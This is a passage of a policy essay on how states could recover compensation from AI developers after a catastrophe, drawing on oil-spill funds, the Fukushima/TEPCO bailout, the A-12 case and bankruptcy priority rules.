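The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds pay for tanker spills when the shipowner and its insurer do not cover the whole loss. Companies that receive oil by sea finance the Funds, and 123 countries belong to the main one, the 1992 Fund. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists more than 150 incidents since 1978 and gives the available compensation as up to $1 billion. It does not give an overall recovery rate.

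The funds can pay large numbers of people fairly quickly. The tanker Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in February 2023. By the end of 2025, 36,873 claims had received a payment, and the 1992 Fund had paid 2.4 billion pesos (roughly $41 million). Recovering money takes much longer, and sometimes there is no one to recover it from. The barge Gulfstream, which capsized off Tobago in 2024, had no insurer and no known owner. Angola arrested the tug that had been towing it, but the tug escaped. By the end of 2025 the fund had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly $6.5 million) and had no one to recover it from. A state would be in the same position if an anonymous group altered a freely downloaded model and used it in an attack, unless the law let the state sue the original developer.

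The Terranova, which sank in Manila Bay in 2024, is a better precedent for the payer. The treaty limits the owner's liability to 4.51 million special drawing rights, or about $6 million. But the owner had joined an industry agreement under which it and its insurer reimburse the fund up to 20 million special drawing rights, or about $28 million. The fund does not have to prove that anyone was careless. A government could demand a similar agreement from AI developers. This one works partly because the insurers deal with the fund repeatedly and want to stay on good terms with it.

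A rich defendant does not guarantee a large recovery. In December 2007 a crane barge hit the tanker Hebei Spirit off South Korea and caused a huge oil spill. According to Interspill's *Current IOPC Fund Issues*, the 1992 Fund and the tanker's owner and insurer brought recourse actions against two Samsung companies in January 2009. Samsung Heavy Industries, which had chartered the barge, asked a Seoul court to limit its liability, as maritime law allowed it to do. IOPC Funds (2019) report that the court set the limit at 5.6 billion won, or £3.8 million. Samsung could have paid far more. The most the 1992 Fund could pay for the disaster was about 320 billion won, nearly sixty times Samsung's limit.

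Delay has so far protected another defendant. The tanker Prestige broke up off Spain in November 2002 and spilled 63,000 tonnes of oil. Ten years later, the 1992 Fund went to court in France against the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), which had certified the ship. ABS argued that it had sovereign immunity, that American courts had already cleared it, that the treaty channeled liability to the shipowner, and that the claim was too late. France's highest court rejected the immunity argument in 2019. But Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* reports that in February 2025 a court in Bordeaux dismissed the claim as too late, applying the treaty's six-year limit instead of the ten-year limit the fund had relied on. The fund's member countries supported an appeal. An outside firm that had certified an AI model as safe could use most of the same arguments.

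Spain did better in court but was not paid quickly. Comité Maritime International reports that Spain's Supreme Court awarded €1,439 million in damages in 2018 and held the ship's insurer liable for up to $1 billion. The insurer has spent years resisting enforcement in the English courts.

Courts abroad can also refuse to enforce a judgment. InterManager's *IMO Updates* describes a French judgment that an older oil fund won against an insurer after the Vistabella spill of 1991. In 2012 an appeal court in Trinidad and Tobago refused to enforce it on grounds of public policy. Most governments that compensated AI victims would have to collect from a developer based in the United States, where courts generally do not enforce foreign taxes and penalties. The developer would probably argue that a foreign government's special claim was a penalty. Governments could reduce this risk by requiring foreign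 developers to keep insurance or other security in the country before doing business there.

BP was easier to collect from after Deepwater Horizon. It set up a $20 billion trust for claims, and GAO said the government's financial risk depended closely on whether BP and the other responsible companies could pay. BP also had wells, refineries and customers in the United States that it wanted to keep. A large American AI developer would be in much the same position with the U.S. government.

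### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactors to melt down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and well over 100,000 people left their homes. Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), liable without limit, regardless of fault, but required it to hold only ¥120 billion of financial security (about $1.5 billion at the time). The law exempted accidents caused by an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government maintained that the exemption did not apply. TEPCO therefore owed far more than it could pay.

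TEPCO also supplied electricity to the Tokyo region and had borrowed heavily from Japanese banks and bondholders. The government decided not to let it fail. In August 2011 parliament authorized a new public corporation to finance the compensation, in four steps:

1. The government gives the corporation special bonds, which it cashes as money is needed.
2. The corporation passes the money to TEPCO as a grant, and TEPCO pays the victims.
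3. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies pay the corporation a general contribution every year. TEPCO pays an extra contribution when its profits allow.
4. The corporation pays what it collects to the treasury.

TEPCO records the grants as income without a matching debt. If it had recorded them as loans, its liabilities would have exceeded its assets, making it insolvent.

In July 2012 the corporation also bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares, which gave it just over half the votes and the option to raise that to more than two-thirds. The government could then replace the management and direct the company's recovery plan. By 2025 TEPCO had paid out roughly ¥11 trillion, including charges for decontamination. In December 2023 the government raised its estimate of the accident's total cost to ¥23.4 trillion (about $160 billion).

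| Cost | Estimate | Planned source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | ¥9.2 trillion | Contributions from TEPCO and other nuclear companies, and charges for using the grid |
| Decontamination | ¥4.0 trillion | Sale of the state's TEPCO shares |
| Interim storage of contaminated soil | ¥2.2 trillion | Public money |
| Decommissioning the plant | ¥8.0 trillion | TEPCO |

Repaying ¥9.2 trillion would take 46 years if the contributions brought in about ¥200 billion a year, which is close to their usual level. The state charges TEPCO no interest. At an interest rate of 1.5 percent, those payments would be worth only about ¥6.6 trillion at the start, so taxpayers would lose more than a quarter of the value even if the full amount were repaid. The share sale is even less certain, because raising ¥4 trillion requires a price of around ¥1,500 a share, and the shares have traded well below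 that since the accident. In the three months to June 2025, TEPCO lost more than ¥850 billion, mainly because it had to provide for the removal of melted fuel.

Much of the money also comes from people who had nothing to do with the accident. Other nuclear companies pay about two-thirds of the general contributions and can pass the cost on to their customers. TEPCO's shareholders lost most of their investment, but the government did not cancel their shares. Its bondholders continued to be paid in full. A lender who expected the same treatment would have little reason to ask an AI developer about safety.

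The government had no claim against TEPCO for fault and did not sue on that basis. In 2012, shareholders sued former executives on TEPCO's behalf for failing to protect the plant against a large tsunami. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.3 trillion, probably the largest award ever made against individuals in Japan. They could have paid only a tiny part of it. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the decision, holding that the executives did not have strong enough grounds to foresee a tsunami of that size. The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court, so the ruling may not be final.

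The two courts disagreed about the same warning, a 2002 report by a government body on the chance of a major earthquake off that coast. Because TEPCO was liable regardless of fault, victims received money while that dispute was still in court. A state that had to prove an AI developer was at fault could face the same dispute over how seriously the developer should have taken an uncertain forecast.

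TEPCO was also better able to repay the state over a long period than most AI developers would be. Its millions of customers needed electricity, and most could not choose another supplier until 2016. An AI developer's customers could move to a rival within weeks of a disaster, and the developer would lose the income it needed to repay the state.

### Why a government might hold back

**The government needs the developer.** If the armed forces used a developer's models to defend their networks, a lawsuit could disrupt that work during the emergency that led to the suit. Officials might also fear that weakening a leading domestic company would help a foreign competitor. But different parts of government have different interests. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion shows that a state attorney general will sue a major developer, even one in his own state, over an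 incident far smaller than a catastrophe. A defense department that bought the company's products might oppose such a suit.

**The lawsuit could destroy the source of repayment.** A $99 billion judgment could bankrupt a developer worth $50 billion, and its researchers would then leave and its customers would cancel. Like any large creditor, a finance ministry might prefer a smaller settlement. The risk of bankruptcy is a good reason to accept less money or wait for it, but it doesn't justify failing to establish whether the developer was at fault.

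**The state may share the blame.** A regulator might have approved the model, or an agency might have connected it to a power grid against the developer's advice. If the state sued, the developer would cite these decisions in its defense, and officials would have to explain them in public.

American law gives some suppliers a defense of this kind. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about but the government did not. A contractor could use the same defense against a government suing through subrogation.

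A Japanese parliamentary commission blamed the Fukushima accident on collusion between the government, regulators and TEPCO. Evacuees sued the state as well as the company, and several high courts held the state liable. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled for the state, reasoning that the accident would probably have happened even if regulators had ordered TEPCO to build tsunami defenses. While defending those cases, the government could hardly have argued that TEPCO should obviously have foreseen the tsunami, because the evacuees would have asked why its own regulators had not.

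A recourse statute can deal with shared blame by reducing the state's claim in proportion to the state's own fault. If a court found the government 20 percent responsible for a $100 billion disaster, the government could recover at most $80 billion. This would be fairer than barring the claim altogether, and it would keep the developer from escaping all liability because of one official's mistake. The government would still face the embarrassment of having its own fault examined in court.

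A lawsuit could expose secrets, because the evidence might include instructions for building a weapon, details of how a model attacks computers, or the military's own uses of it. Secrecy can also prevent the government from recovering money, as it did in an American case. In 1991 the Navy canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion from General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas. The companies replied that the government had withheld information they needed to build the aircraft. The courts could not examine that defense without exposing military secrets. In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not enforce its demand if secrecy prevented the companies from presenting a valid defense, and left both sides where they had been when the case began.

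The parties settled in 2014, 23 years after the cancellation, for goods and credits worth about $400 million. An AI statute could let judges and developers' lawyers with security clearance hear secret evidence in private. Without such a procedure, the state could lose its claim because the model was so dangerous that the evidence had to stay secret.

### Who should decide whether to sue

A government with these conflicts should not have sole control of the claim. One remedy is an independent recovery body with its own budget. Ministers would not be able to dismiss its members for bringing an unwelcome case, and the law could require it to sue whenever investigators found enough evidence.

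France has tried such a duty with FIVA, its compensation fund for asbestos victims. Bourg-Broc's *Question écrite n° 88222* reports that a parliamentary inquiry into asbestos found that the law required FIVA to bring a recovery claim in every case. The inquiry proposed limiting the duty to cases in which a claim would benefit the victim or the public finances. That was sensible for a fund with thousands of small claims, some of them against companies that no longer existed. The case for such a limit is much weaker after an AI catastrophe, because there would be only a few defendants and the sums would justify almost any legal bill. The recovery body would still need permission to drop a hopeless case.

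A duty to publish reasons would make that permission harder to abuse. The swine flu act of 1976 required the administration to explain to Congress why it was not seeking recovery. An AI law could go further and require the recovery body to publish its estimate of the claim, the evidence of fault, the developer's finances and the reasons for any settlement. The body could withhold facts that would help an attacker, but would have to show them to a court. Ministers who believed that national security required stopping the case could do so only by sending the legislature a signed order, which they would have to defend themselves.

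Recovery is also more likely if the people who paid have some influence over the claim. Oil receivers finance the 1992 Fund, and whatever it recovers can reduce what they pay. Taxpayers have the same interest, but each loses too little to campaign about it. If other AI developers had contributed to the compensation fund, they would have a strong reason to insist on recovery from the developer at fault. Because they would also be that developer's competitors, they should be able to demand a decision from the recovery body but not run the lawsuit.

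Finally, the law could let someone else sue if the recovery body did nothing for, say, two years. TEPCO's shareholders did something similar after the Fukushima disaster, suing the company's former executives when the company would not. The US False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that have defrauded the government and keep part of what they recover, usually 15 to 30 percent. On a $50 billion recovery, that would be an excessive $7.5 billion to $15 billion, so an AI law would need to offer a much smaller share.

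### What the developers could pay

Trout used figures from mid-2025 to estimate which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, and several of those figures are now far out of date. He put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion, but Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that it had passed $65 billion. He used a valuation of $300 billion for OpenAI. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

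OpenAI might not be able to cover a $100 billion loss, even though the loss is only about 7 percent of that valuation. The valuation is based on the price investors will pay for a small part of the company, not on the money it holds. The $30 billion that OpenAI was trying to raise would cover less than a third of the loss, and the company presumably had other plans for it. Annualized revenue is also a poor guide to what OpenAI could pay, because it is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, before subtracting the cost of computing power and staff.

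The largest technology companies are better able to pay. SiliconANGLE reported in July 2026 that Alphabet planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for the year. Alphabet could probably free up $100 billion by delaying half of that spending, but even it would have much more trouble paying for a $1 trillion disaster.

A developer's value would also fall after the disaster, just as the state made its claim. BP's shares lost about half their value in the two months after the Deepwater Horizon blowout, and TEPCO's lost about nine-tenths in three months. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion causes a disaster and owes the state $100 billion.

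| Fall in the value of the business | Value left to meet the claim | Most the state can collect | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| 80% | $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 95% | $50 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |

The table excludes other debts and assumes that the company can turn its remaining value into cash by selling new shares. Investors might refuse to buy those shares while criminal inquiries and other lawsuits continue.

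Selling the developer's assets would probably raise much less. Trout points out that startups' assets are mostly intangibles, such as algorithms and brands, or their staff's knowledge. Intangible assets are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and staff can leave for a competitor, especially in California, where noncompete agreements are void. The model itself may be the most valuable asset, but the state probably couldn't auction a model that had just helped cause a catastrophe, and nobody would need to buy it if thieves had published its weights. Buyers would want the chips and data centers, but the developer may only rent them or may have pledged them to a lender.

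### Priority over lenders

Suppose the developer goes bankrupt and its assets sell for $30 billion. Lenders have first claim on $20 billion of that, from chips and buildings pledged as collateral, and other creditors are owed $11 billion. If the state's $99 billion claim ranks equally with those other creditors, the state receives about $9 billion of the remaining $10 billion. If the law puts the state ahead of everyone, including the lenders, it receives the full $30 billion.

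American law gives the federal government priority over some creditors of an insolvent debtor, but not in bankruptcy court, so Congress would have to write the priority into the bankruptcy code. Lenders would respond by charging AI developers more or by inspecting their safety before lending. Inspections would be useful, since a bank financing a $10 billion data center can demand information that the public never sees. But higher borrowing costs would hurt small developers most, because they cannot finance themselves from other businesses. The priority should apply only to loans made after the law takes effect, because earlier lenders had no chance to charge for the risk.

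### Payment in instalments or shares

The state might collect more by keeping the developer in business. Suppose the state would collect $20 billion in a bankruptcy, but the developer could pay $5 billion a year for 20 years if it kept operating. At an interest rate of 4 percent, those payments are worth about $68 billion today. At 10 percent, a rate that allows for the chance that the developer fails before it finishes paying, they are worth about $43 billion, still more than twice what the state would collect in a bankruptcy. The payment agreement should ban dividends and large payments to a parent company until the state has been paid in full, and let the state demand the whole balance if the developer breaks that ban.

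Instalments soften the threat to the owners, who keep a company they would have lost in bankruptcy. The state can avoid this by taking shares instead of cash. If the developer's business is worth $50 billion in operation and $20 billion broken up, the state could take 90 percent of the shares. Its stake would be worth $45 billion on paper, and the owners would keep $5 billion. The company would not have to sell anything or find money during a crisis. Current managers would have good reason to fear this outcome, since a new majority owner could dismiss them.

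The state could also accept payment in kind. In the A-12 settlement, Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, supplied three aircraft. An AI developer might offer computing power or free use of its models. The developer could easily overprice these, and accepting them would make the government more dependent on the company it had sued.

Both instalments and shares give the state an interest in the developer's profits. Japan's plan for TEPCO relies on restarting nuclear reactors, because the company cannot otherwise earn enough to repay the state. Other parts of the government decide whether those reactors are safe. A state that owned most of an AI developer would earn more if the company released its next model early. To limit this conflict, the law could place the shares in a trust that has no contact with the safety regulator and must sell them within a fixed period. It could also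 require a regulator outside the finance ministry to approve each new model and set a minimum repayment that does not rise with the developer's sales.
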